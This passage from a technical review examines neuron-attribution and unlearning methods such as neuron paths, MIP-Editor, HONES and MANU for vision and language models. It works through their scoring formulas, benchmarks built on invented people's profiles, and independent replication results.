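Here z̄ₗ is the activation of the selected vision neuron in layer l, and hₗ is the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to that activation. The squared slope is a common estimate of Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change. Li and colleagues considered it better suited to vision layers, which have many dimensions, correlated neighbouring patches and many redundant parameters.

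Squaring removes the sign of the slope. A neuron that raises the answer's log-probability by 0.2 per unit of activation and one that lowers it by 0.2 therefore count equally if their activations are equal, even though zeroing the second would make the unwanted answer more likely. The score keeps the sign of the activation, so a neuron with a strongly negative activation lowers the path's score however much it affects the answer.

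The search is the same greedy procedure, run once for each path. Taken literally, with 20 steps, it needs 36,864 × 20, or about 737,000, forward and backward passes for one image in ViT-B-16. Wang and colleagues reported that an experiment on 50,000 images took 10 to 20 hours. At 737,000 passes per image, that would require over 500,000 passes per second. Like Dai and colleagues, they presumably scaled many neurons together, perhaps a whole layer at a time.

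LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models used to test MIP-Editor, has about 352,000 neurons in its language layers, so 20 steps per neuron would take about seven million passes for one example. Li and colleagues' formula for the amount of computation gives a higher figure, by a factor equal to the number of layers, because it counts the work of collecting slopes from all the earlier layers for each candidate. This factor looks unnecessary, because a single backward pass supplies all those slopes.

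### The scores of two backup neurons

The redundant toy model from the first section shows what joint scaling adds. Its output is

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

with a = b = 1. The slope for each neuron is 1 minus the other's activation, so a neuron scaled alone scores 0.

Scaling both activations together to the fraction α makes each slope 1 − α, which averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its average slope gives ½ for a and ½ for b. These add up to 1, the output lost when both go to zero. Joint scaling therefore measures the contribution that both single-neuron scores miss.

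The published formula adds up the activations, adds up the slopes and multiplies the two sums. This multiplies each activation by its own slope, but also a's activation by b's slope and b's activation by a's slope. The result is (1 + 1) × (½ + ½) = 2, twice the true effect. The table compares the scores, with y as the answer's probability and 20 steps for MIP-Editor.

| Score | a alone | a and b together |
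|---|---|---|
| Output lost by zeroing | 0 | 1 |
| Each activation with its own slope | 0 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 2 |
| MIP-Editor, text | 0 | 38 |
| MIP-Editor, image | 0 | about 563 |

The image score is large because the slope of a log-probability is the slope of the probability divided by the probability itself. This makes it steepest when the answer is least likely, and squaring widens the difference. The first of the 20 steps, with both neurons at 5% of their normal activation, contributes about two-thirds of the total. The toy model is an extreme case because the answer's probability falls to zero, but the image score generally gives most weight to states far from the model's normal operation.

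### When the extra terms change the ranking

If all the activations on a path are equal, the extra terms only multiply the correct total by the number of neurons on the path. The greedy search compares paths of equal length, so this doesn't change which path it chooses. The first layer is also unaffected, because a single neuron has no other neuron's slope to pair with.

The ranking can change when activations differ. Suppose the path so far contains one neuron, with an activation of 1 and an average slope of 0.3, and the next layer has three candidates. For simplicity, assume the slopes don't depend on which candidate is added.

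| Candidate | Activation | Average slope | Correct total | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| R | −2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 |

Candidate R adds the most to the answer because its activation and slope are both negative, so their product is positive. The published score still ranks it last. Candidate Q ranks first, even though it adds nothing to the answer, because the score multiplies Q's large activation by the slope of the neuron already on the path.

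The error probably matters more in deep models, since a path through 24 layers has 24 correct terms and 552 extra ones. It may also matter more in gated language models, where activations can be strongly negative, than in the vision transformers that Wang and colleagues studied. Because of the error, the search may have missed better paths, and a high joint score is poor evidence of a large joint effect. The error does not undermine the study's removal tests, which directly measured the effect of zeroing the chosen neurons.

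### What a greedy search misses

Joint scaling can detect a pair of backup neurons only if the search tries them together. Suppose a is in the first layer and b is in the second. The search scores a while b is still active, so a gets 0. In Wang and colleagues' published version, the best score starts at 0 and only a higher score can replace it, so the search never picks a. When the search reaches the second layer, a is still fully active, so b adds nothing either. The final path contains neither neuron, although together they produce the whole output.

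MIP-Editor starts its best score at minus infinity, so it always picks some neuron. It could select neuron a if no other neuron in the layer scored above zero, and it would then find neuron b in the next layer. But whether it selects a depends on the order in which the search tries tied neurons.

Two neurons in the same layer that back each other up are a further problem, because a path with one neuron per layer cannot contain both. Wang and colleagues' top-k version keeps several neurons per layer, but it scores each one with the path so far, not with the others in its layer, so both backups would again score zero. Scaling a whole layer together, as their code may do, would give both credit, but it would not help when the backups are in different layers.

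Learned masks select from all layers together, but when two components can back each other up, a mask may keep only one of them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared scores for attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. It found that two kinds of learned mask did better than integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, on addition but worse on most tests of subject–verb agreement.

### A path is not a circuit

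The joint score fixes every selected neuron at a chosen fraction of its activation, so a change in an earlier neuron cannot alter a later one on the path. The slope of the earlier neuron therefore leaves out any effect that passes through the later one, and twelve unconnected neurons could score as highly as twelve that pass information to one another. Both papers describe a neuron path as a route along which information travels, but the joint score does not test this.

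Influence patterns measure the links between neurons by multiplying the slope of each neuron with respect to the one before it. Removing the neurons they picked did less damage in the tests, so the most strongly connected chain is not necessarily the set whose removal does the most damage.

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both the units and the connections in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". Their two measures correspond to the keep-only and removal tests, except that they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. "Faithfulness" is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when only the circuit works normally. "Completeness" is the share that remains when only the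 circuit is disabled, so lower is better.

About 200 neurons were nearly enough to pass both tests. Arora and colleagues had scored each neuron separately, using a single slope from a version of the model in which linear approximations replaced the nonlinear steps. Backup neurons outside the selection would have preserved the preference in the removal test, so such backups seem to play little part in this task.

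To test the connections, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 possible links per example. They scored each link by multiplying the first neuron's activation by the slope of the second neuron with respect to the first, then weighted the result by the second neuron's importance to the output. They blocked routes through other feed-forward layers so that the score covered only the direct effect. They then kept the highest-scoring links, disabled the rest and ran the model again, whereas a path search includes no comparable test. With about 100,000 links, the model kept over 80% of its preference for the right verb.

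The number of neurons per layer also varies within a circuit. Arora and colleagues studied a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and picked 23 neurons by hand from 257 with high scores. Four of the 23 were in layer 21, and none were in layers 7 to 12. Suppressing the two neurons associated with Texas made the model name capitals of other states, which is good evidence that they carry an intermediate step. Because the neurons were picked by hand, their exact distribution across layers is less informative, but it doesn't support the assumption that every layer needs its own important neuron.

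Work on vision models has also moved from studying single neurons to studying the connections between them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds circuits for visual concepts by scoring how much one neuron depends on another and how closely their meanings match.

### HONES: scoring neurons through attention heads

A neuron's score can also take account of a task's pathways through attention heads, which move information between positions. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) introduced HONES, a method for models that take images and text. HONES first finds the heads that matter for a task by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much performance falls. It keeps the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

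HONES then measures how much each neuron directly favours the correct answer. This contribution, c, is the neuron's activation multiplied by the match between its output weights and the vector that the model uses to score the answer's words. HONES disrupts each important head h in turn and measures the contribution again, as c_h. The neuron's score is

score = Σₕ wₕ × average of max(0, c − c_h)

The weight wₕ is the head's share of the total importance of the selected heads, and the average is over examples. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 normally, 0.2 when a head with a weight of 0.75 is disrupted, and 0.9 when a head with a weight of 0.25 is disrupted. The first disruption lowers the contribution by 0.6, and the second raises it, which counts as zero, so the neuron's score is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0, or 0.45. A neuron that contributes 2.0 whichever head is disrupted scores zero, because it does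 not depend on the task's pathways.

The table shows the average relative drop in performance after switching off the top-scoring 1% of neurons. The four tasks were answering questions about images, reading text in them, writing captions and matching captions to images.

| Selection | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
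| HONES without heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Mean activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Most of the gain came from using the right heads. On questions about images, HONES also did more damage than a gradient-based score, with drops of 27.3% and 20.8% in LLaVA. HONES took 8.3 seconds per example, compared with 46.5 for the gradient-based score.

HONES still scores each neuron separately, but by what the neuron contributes rather than what the model loses without it. Two neurons that back each other up can therefore both score well if both depend on an important head. However, neurons that supply information to the important heads score zero, because disrupting a head cannot change a neuron in an earlier layer. HONES also counts only direct contributions to the answer, so it gives little credit to neurons that affect the answer through later layers.

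Wang, Hu and Jiang did not compare HONES with neuron paths. The published losses for the two methods are not comparable, because 1% of LLaVA's neurons is about 3,500, while a path in ViT-B-16 has 12 neurons.

The results also suggest that the neurons whose removal does the most damage are often poor targets for selective unlearning. In Qwen, switching off neurons important only for questions about images reduced performance on those questions by 14.8%. Switching off neurons important for both those questions and caption matching reduced performance on the questions by 26.0% and on caption matching by 3.4%.

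## Paths against single neurons in a multimodal model

The main evidence that neuron paths work better than single-neuron scores for unlearning comes from Li and colleagues, who compared MIP-Editor's paths with the neurons that MANU selects in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model that takes images and text. The paths did better in both a keep-only test and a removal test. MIP-Editor also removed far more of the unwanted knowledge than MANU, but most of the forgetting came from retraining the neurons on its paths after zeroing them.

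### Benchmarks of invented people

Most of these tests used MLLMU-Bench, which Liu, Dou and colleagues built from profiles of 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities (*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, 2024). The same group later developed MANU. Each invented person has a computer-generated face and a profile written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with details such as a home, a job and a hobby.

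Experimenters train a model on all the invented profiles and then try to remove 5%, 10% or 15% of them. The remaining invented people form the retain set. Experimenters use questions about the celebrities, who are not part of this training, to check whether unlearning damages older knowledge. A separate test set covers the removed people again, with reworded questions and images of their faces from new angles.

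Half of the questions come with a picture and half are text alone. Some are multiple choice, some ask for a free answer, and some give only a name and a sentence with a blank. ROUGE-L scores the free answers by finding the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the model's answer and the correct one, then dividing the length of that series by the length of the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer is "The person works as a software engineer" and the model replies "The person works as a graphic designer". Five of the seven words match, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.71 even though the fact is wrong. A fairly high score may therefore mean only that the model can still write a sentence in the right form.

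The second benchmark, CLEAR, adds portraits to TOFU's fictional authors. It covers 200 authors, with 3,770 questions about images and 4,000 about text. Li and colleagues found that small changes to the training settings often made a model collapse on CLEAR, so they treated their results on this benchmark as supplementary.

### Keeping only the top neurons

For the keep-only test, Li and colleagues used the 5% forget set of MLLMU-Bench. They kept the top k neurons in every language layer and every vision layer, zeroed the rest and measured ROUGE-L on the free answers. They did this once with neurons from the path search and once with neurons ranked by MANU.

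Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 language layers with 11,008 neurons each and 32 vision layers with 3,420 neurons each. The same k is therefore a much larger share of a vision layer, as the table shows.

| k | Share of a language layer | Share of a vision layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07% | 0.23% | Both selections score low |
| 32 | 0.29% | 0.94% | Paths improve beyond this point |
| 512 | 4.7% | 15.0% | Paths peak near here, MANU lags |
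| 8,192 | 74.4% | 100% | MANU nearly matches the paths |

The two curves must meet once the test keeps every neuron. At k = 8,192 it already keeps all the vision neurons and three-quarters of the language neurons, so the curves are close, as expected. The comparison at k = 512 is more informative. The path selection reached its best score there with 34,816 neurons, or 6.9% of the total, while MANU's selection of the same size did worse.

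Li and colleagues concluded that paths capture "richer and more functionally critical information". The curves support the claim that this selection is better at keeping the model working, but give much less support to the idea that it contains the knowledge to be forgotten.

When only the selected neurons were kept, scores rose on both the forget set and the questions about other people. If these neurons mainly held facts about the people in the forget set, keeping only them should have preserved answers about those people better than answers about everyone else. The selection may also have included neurons for reading a question and composing a reply, which every answer needs. ROUGE-L makes these two cases hard to distinguish because so much of the score depends on the form of the sentence. The test therefore shows that the selected neurons are sufficient for much of the model's general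 performance on these questions, but it doesn't show where the model stores the facts.

### Why MANU is a weak comparison

MANU's forget-to-retain ratio helps it avoid removing neurons that the model needs for other things. That makes sense for removal, but it is a disadvantage in a keep-only test. A neuron that helps with grammar in every answer has a ratio near 1, so it ranks below a neuron that does little except on the forget set. The test therefore zeroes the grammar neuron and keeps the other one.

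The path score has no such penalty, since it ignores the retain set and measures only influence on the expected answer. It differs in at least two other ways: it uses gradients rather than activity, and it scores neurons across layers together. Li and colleagues attributed the gap to scoring across layers, but any of the three differences could produce it.

Like the tests on vision transformers, these tests included no comparison with the knowledge-neuron score or a random selection, so MANU's ranking might do no better than chance at keeping a model working.

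Li and colleagues also do not explain how the path search produced 512 neurons per layer. The published algorithm adds one neuron in each layer, which gives 68 for the whole model. To extend it, they could have repeated the search while excluding the neurons already found, pooled the paths from many examples, or ranked all the neurons in a layer and taken the top k.

The running time suggests that the method uses some form of ranking. Li, Li and colleagues write in *MIP-Editor*, the method's code repository, that recomputing the paths may take several hours. Scoring the model's 505,728 neurons one at a time would take longer, so the code presumably scores many at once. If it then takes the top k from each layer, the 512 neurons are those with the highest individual ranks rather than a group chosen for its combined effect. At that size, the experiment would compare two single-neuron rankings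 within each layer.

In either case, the curve provides little support for the paths that MIP-Editor edits. These paths contain one neuron per layer, and even eight per layer left the model with low scores.

### Removing the top five

Li and colleagues also zeroed the top five neurons chosen by activation, by MANU or by the path search, and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer changed. Zeroing the path neurons changed the score most, both on multiple-choice questions with pictures and on free answers.

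This is a better test of influence, because it does not disable nearly everything else in the model. But the measure is the average absolute change, which ignores whether scores rise or fall. If zeroing raises the score of one correct answer by 0.05 and lowers another by 0.05, the average absolute change is 0.05 even though the average score is unchanged. Balogh found such rises in GPT-2 small.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because Li and colleagues describe the quantity both as a probability and as a logit, the score before conversion to a probability. In the AAAI conference version of their paper, the chart's scale ends at 0.06. A change of 0.06 would be six percentage points if the quantity is a probability, but would alter the odds by only about 6% if it is the logit of the correct answer.

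The path neurons did well in both tests, which fits the view that they strongly influence the output. But a neuron that every answer depends on would also do well in both, and the top-five test did not compare damage on the forget set with damage on the retain set.

### The retraining step

After zeroing the neurons on both paths, MIP-Editor trains them again. Li and colleagues expected zeroing to damage some general knowledge, because the forget and retain sets rely on some of the same neurons. Retraining is meant to restore that knowledge while keeping the unwanted facts out.

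The training uses a technique called representation misdirection. Let h be the original model's internal state for some input at a chosen layer, and let h′ be the edited model's state for the same input. For each input in the forget set, the method sets a target

t = λ × |h| × u

where u is a random direction, |h| is the length of h, and λ sets the length of the target relative to h. Training then minimises

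average of |h′ − t|² on the forget set + γ × average of |h′ − h|² on the retain set

The first term moves the model's state for a forgotten person towards the random target. The second keeps its state for everyone else close to the original, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

In two dimensions, h might be (3, 4), with a length of 5. If λ is 1 and the random direction is (0.8, −0.6), the target is (4, −3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to h. The internal state of the language layers has 2,048 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to h. A state near the target therefore retains very little of what the original state contained about the person.

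This differs from deletion because the edited model has learned a new response to certain faces and names, and the neurons on the paths are active again in the finished model. To give that response, the model must still distinguish these people from others, at least up to the layer where the training acts.

Two details of the retraining are unclear. Li and colleagues describe another term that trains the model on the correct answers for the retain set, but their final formula leaves it out. They also state that only the path neurons change, but their settings include LoRA, which learns a compact update to a whole weight matrix, and they do not explain how they confined that update to a few neurons. With one neuron per layer, the paths contain about 344,000 weights, or roughly 0.01% of the model, which is very little to account for the changes that followed.

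### Strong forgetting in Qwen, less in LLaVA

The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench with the 5% forget set. Gradient difference is a standard baseline that trains the whole model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.

| Model and method | Forget, with picture | Retain, with picture | Forget, text only | Retain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 39.2% | 37.7% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
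| Qwen, gradient difference | 32.0% | 32.8% | 46.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen, MANU | 36.0% | 34.5% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen, MIP-Editor | 4.8% | 58.2% | 9.6% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA, original | 56.8% | 51.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaVA, gradient difference | 54.4% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 49.8% |
| LLaVA, MANU | 56.0% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA, MIP-Editor | 38.4% | 47.2% | 36.8% | 47.3% |

MIP-Editor made Qwen forget far more than the other methods did. The forget set contains 25 people with five picture questions each, and Qwen's correct answers fell from 49 to 6 out of 125. If each question has four options, a model that had never met these people would get about 31 right by guessing. A model that gets only 6 right either avoids the correct option, which requires some knowledge of it, or often fails to give a valid choice. The second explanation seems more likely, since the training deliberately scrambles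 the model's internal state for these people.

Accuracy on the retain set also rose, from 37.7% to 58.2%, which Li and colleagues present as a 54% improvement in the retention of general knowledge. However, a method that only preserved knowledge would leave accuracy near 37.7%, and so would the part of the formula that holds the model's states close to the original. The extra 20 points suggest that the model received more training on the retain set's correct answers and improved because it had learned those profiles poorly before. The gain therefore does not show that the edit was precise.

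The damage to retained knowledge was clearer on text questions, where accuracy fell by 10.4 points on the retain set and 40 points on the forget set. Forgetting on text questions was also weaker when there were more people to remove. Accuracy on text questions about the removed people fell only from 54.8% to 36.4% with the 10% forget set, and from 49.9% to 33.1% with the 15% set. On picture questions it stayed below 7% in both cases. MIP-Editor was meant to make forgetting consistent between pictures and text, but in Qwen it did so only for the smallest forget set.

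The LLaVA results are much less striking. MIP-Editor lowered accuracy on the forget set by 18.4 points with pictures and 13.6 without, and lowered it on the retain set by about five points. Another training method, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set and holds it to them elsewhere, caused more forgetting on picture questions, at 32.8%. But it reduced retain-set accuracy to 38.3%, so MIP-Editor still balanced forgetting and retention better.

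On CLEAR, the side effects depended on the model. In Qwen, accuracy on picture questions fell from 72.3% to 3.2% for the people to forget and from 73.4% to 24.1% for the people to keep. In LLaVA, it fell from 44.7% to 6.4% for the people to forget but rose from 43.5% to 52.7% for the people to keep.

These scores can miss some kinds of damage, as one example from CLEAR shows. Asked to describe a picture of a woman on rocky ground with a book, the edited Qwen model gave her a different name, as intended, but also put her in a lush meadow with a map. A model that had never learned about the woman would still describe the rocks and the book, so the edit affected more than the link between her face and her name.

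Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether a question concerned the forget set or the retain set. It was right more than 85% of the time for MIP-Editor and about half the time on MLLMU-Bench for the other methods. They count this as a success because it shows that the edit treats the two groups differently. But it could be a drawback for privacy, since unusual outputs might reveal whom the developers had removed. A model retrained from scratch would also answer differently about people it knows and people it doesn't, so testing whether the edit exposes the removed people would require comparing them with complete strangers.

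### Which parts produced the forgetting

Li and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with parts of the method missing or replaced. They list these tests under the 5% forget set.

| Version | Forget, with picture | Retain, with picture | Forget, text only | Retain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% | 37.7% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| Full method | 4.8% | 58.2% | 9.3% | 36.3% |
| Zeroing without misdirection | 43.6% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 52.1% |
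| Ordinary training instead of misdirection | 46.4% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| Language path only | 36.0% | 31.6% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Vision path only | 32.0% | 33.5% | 49.6% | 47.6% |
| Neurons chosen by activation | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Misdirection in the whole model, no zeroing | 8.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% | 11.0% |

The third row matters most for understanding storage because it leaves out the misdirection step. There, the model answered 43.6% of picture questions about the forget set correctly, more than the original model did, so zeroing the paths did not remove this knowledge. It may have had a modest effect on text questions, where accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

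Two accuracies in that row, 43.6% and 42.8%, do not fit 125 questions, where every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.8 points. Both would fit the 250 questions of the 10% forget set, on which the original model scored 37.2% with pictures and 54.8% without. If they came from that set, the conclusion about picture questions would be the same, but the drop on text questions would grow to 12 points. Accuracy on the retain set also rose by several points, which zeroing 68 neurons is unlikely to cause, so this version may still have included some training on the retain set. If so, the row does not isolate the effect of zeroing, though it still shows that the large loss on picture questions depended on misdirection.

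The single-path versions support the same conclusion. Editing only the vision path left accuracy on text questions about the forget set unchanged at 49.6%, because a question without a picture never passes through the vision layers. Editing only the language path lowered it by eight points, and editing both lowered it by about 40. The extra 32 points cannot come from the vision neurons themselves, so they must come from a difference in how the language neurons were trained when both paths were in use. Li and colleagues took these results as proof that both paths are needed to find the knowledge, but the difference in training explains them better.

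When Li and colleagues replaced the path score with a simple activation score, accuracy fell to about 2% on everything. They attributed the drop to scoring neurons one at a time. A more direct explanation is that the whole model often depends on very active neurons, as experiments with selective pruning showed in Llama 2. The drop is a good reason not to choose neurons by activation alone, but the experiment did not compare joint scores with single-neuron gradients.

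The last row gives the best evidence that selecting neurons helps. Applying misdirection to the whole model made it forget almost as much as the full method did, but left accuracy on the retain set at 14.7% with pictures and 11.0% without. Restricting the training to the paths avoided much of this damage. As with SIMU, though, the paths were not compared with an equally small random set of neurons. Changing only 0.01% of the weights may do less harm than changing all of them, whichever neurons those weights belong to.

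### Results from other groups

MIP-Editor has a smaller lead in independent tests. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench with the 10% forget set, using the same model preparation, tuning and evaluation for each. MIP-Editor tied with gradient difference for the highest overall score. Gradient difference caused the most forgetting, while MIP-Editor preserved more of the model's other abilities.

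This differs from the original experiments. With the 10% forget set, Li and colleagues found that Qwen's accuracy on picture questions about the removed people was 30.0% after gradient difference and 5.2% after MIP-Editor. Chen and colleagues used a broader set of measures and caution that a lower score on the forget set can reflect suppressed answers or general damage instead of lost knowledge. The disagreement may come partly from the difference in measures and partly from how well each group tuned the baselines.

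MANU's results also suggest a problem with the baselines. Liu and colleagues had reported that MANU lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the 10% forget set by 10.8 points, averaged over questions with and without pictures. When Li and colleagues ran MANU on the same model, benchmark and share of people, the average fell by only 0.2 points, from 52.6% to 52.4%, so the version that MIP-Editor beat in LLaVA was removing almost nothing.

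Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, found that MANU had strong effects but could be very unselective. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether an answer revealed the true fact. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MANU reduced the share of correct answers from 84.0% to 46.0% on the forget set and from 83.4% to 45.7% on the retain set, a relative loss of about 45% on each, so its neurons were not specific to the people being removed. In LLaVA, the neurons were somewhat specific, as the share fell from 72.0% to 50.0% on the forget set and from 71.1% to 62.9% on the retain set.

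Ko and colleagues also looked for the layers that store facts about a person, which is relevant to the assumption that a path should contain a neuron from every layer. They swapped the picture or name in a question for someone else's, so that LLaVA lost the right answer, then restored the original activations of one component at a time. Restoring feed-forward layers 0 to 5 helped most for names, and layers 7 to 12 helped most for faces. Questions about the same person therefore depend on different layers depending on whether they use a name or a picture, which helps to explain why forgetting in one form often doesn't transfer to the other.

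Activations can show where a model uses information without showing where that information is stored. To test where knowledge is stored, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the model that had learned the profiles into a version that had not. The feed-forward weights of the language layers alone restored about 80% of what feed-forward and attention weights restored together, while attention weights alone restored 58%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some of the knowledge must be recoverable from either set of weights. The largest gains came from feed-forward layers 8 to 15.

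These results support focusing on feed-forward layers, but not spreading the neurons evenly, one per layer. They also raise doubts about editing the vision layers. Ko and colleagues used squared slopes to estimate which parameters mattered for facts about a person and which mattered for visible details such as hair colour. The two sets overlapped most in the vision layers and the part that connects them to the language layers, and least in the language model's feed-forward layers. Editing the vision layers is therefore more likely to disrupt the model's processing of visible details, as may have happened with the woman in the meadow.

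Ko and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers with the strongest effect, and also trained the model to keep its old answers about visible details. Qwen's correct answers fell to 36.0% on the forget set and 74.9% on the retain set. Without these two measures, the same kind of forgetting left 60.0% on the forget set and 73.5% on the retain set. Their approach trains whole layers instead of zeroing neurons, and it was much more selective than MANU in the same model.

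## Unlearning when the storage location is known

When an attempt to remove knowledge fails, the scoring rule may have picked the wrong neurons, or the right neurons may have been a poor place to intervene. Experimenters can separate these explanations by deciding in advance which weights will learn a piece of knowledge. Chang and colleagues did this in the INJ benchmark, which they used to grade scoring methods. Later experiments use the same approach to test whether knowing the location improves unlearning.

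### Editing a fact away from its apparent location

Doubts about this began with work on changing facts. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, the technique that Ko and colleagues later applied to names and faces. Instead of swapping a name or picture, Hase and colleagues added noise to the words for the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". They then restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at once and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

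tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Next, they used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of that answer rose as a share of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

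ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the result also held for editing methods whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on four other tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2 percentage points of the variation in success. They reached the same conclusion when they replaced causal tracing with a method that zeroes a layer's representations.

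Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit to one layer can override information from several other layers. They also pointed out that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where to change the weights. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether editing would work better if the true storage location were known.

### A known region against a random one

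A controlled experiment presented at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, tested unlearning when the storage location is known. The experimenters used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and tried to remove the answers to 10% of TOFU's 4,000 questions about fictional authors.

The experimenters first tested three existing ways of choosing where to train: activation size, WAGLE and MemFlex. The last two compare gradients on the forget and retain sets. Each method ranked the neurons' output vectors, and the experimenters trained only the top 10%. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model. For comparison, they also trained a random 10% and averaged the results over three draws.

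The memory score is the share of an answer that the model can complete without being shown it. A model that needs the first four words of a ten-word answer scores 0.6. Methods were compared at many strengths of unlearning by blending the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotting retention against forgetting, and taking the area under the curve. The comparison also used TOFU's own measure of forgetting, recorded when general performance had fallen by 5%. This measure is negative, and values closer to zero are better.

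| Output vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forgetting | OLMo, area | OLMo, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best on both measures in both models, though in Llama its lead over WAGLE in area was tiny. The comparison may also be unfair to WAGLE, which was designed to score individual weights, and to MemFlex, which was designed to score larger modules.

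These methods might have failed because they chose the wrong neurons, so the experimenters next controlled where each model stored the forget set. They first trained all of each model's parameters on the retain set. Then they trained only a random 10% of the output vectors (about 46,000 neurons in Llama) on the forget set. Finally, they tried to unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

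They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods: NPO; weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which raises the error most on tokens the model is confident about; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know"; and representation misdirection (RMU), which MIP-Editor uses after zeroing. The area under the curve was nearly the same for both regions.

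| Method | Llama, known region | Llama, random region | OLMo, known region | OLMo, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the known region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. No difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). This does not prove that the regions are equivalent, but the largest difference in area between them was 0.007, while the differences between unlearning methods were often more than ten times as large.

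All four methods work indirectly, by changing the model's answers or internal states, so they might not make full use of a known location. The experimenters therefore tried a more direct objective in Llama, training each feed-forward layer to reproduce the output of the model that had never seen the forget set. This worked about as well in the random region as in the region that held the knowledge.

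### How another region can cancel a fact

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that learning a fact added the vector u to the output weights of neuron A, which has an activation of 1 on the relevant question. Subtracting u from those weights would erase the fact. But if neuron B has an activation of ½ on the same question, adding −2u to its output weights has the same effect there:

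1 × u + ½ × (−2u) = 0

The fact is still in neuron A's weights, and neuron B cancels it. If a reworded question lowers B's activation to ¼ and leaves A's at 1, the total is ½u, so half of the fact's contribution returns. If B is active on an unrelated question, it adds an unwanted vector. With tens of thousands of neurons to adjust, training can probably find changes that cancel the fact on many questions and do little harm elsewhere.

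The EMNLP experiment measured what the models answered, so it could not show whether the fact had been erased or other weights were cancelling it out. Further training might show which, because it could disturb the cancelling weights and make the fact reappear in the model's answers.

### LACUNA: personal data in reserved weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in models where the storage location was known. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented people's emails, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and reserved a different random 5% of the eligible weights for each group. Training on a passage about someone could change only the weights reserved for that person's group, while training on ordinary text could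 change any weight.

The reserved weights were individual weights scattered throughout the model, except in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. In early trials, reserving whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well for memorisation. With only 1% or 2% of the weights reserved per group, neither model could memorise enough of the data.

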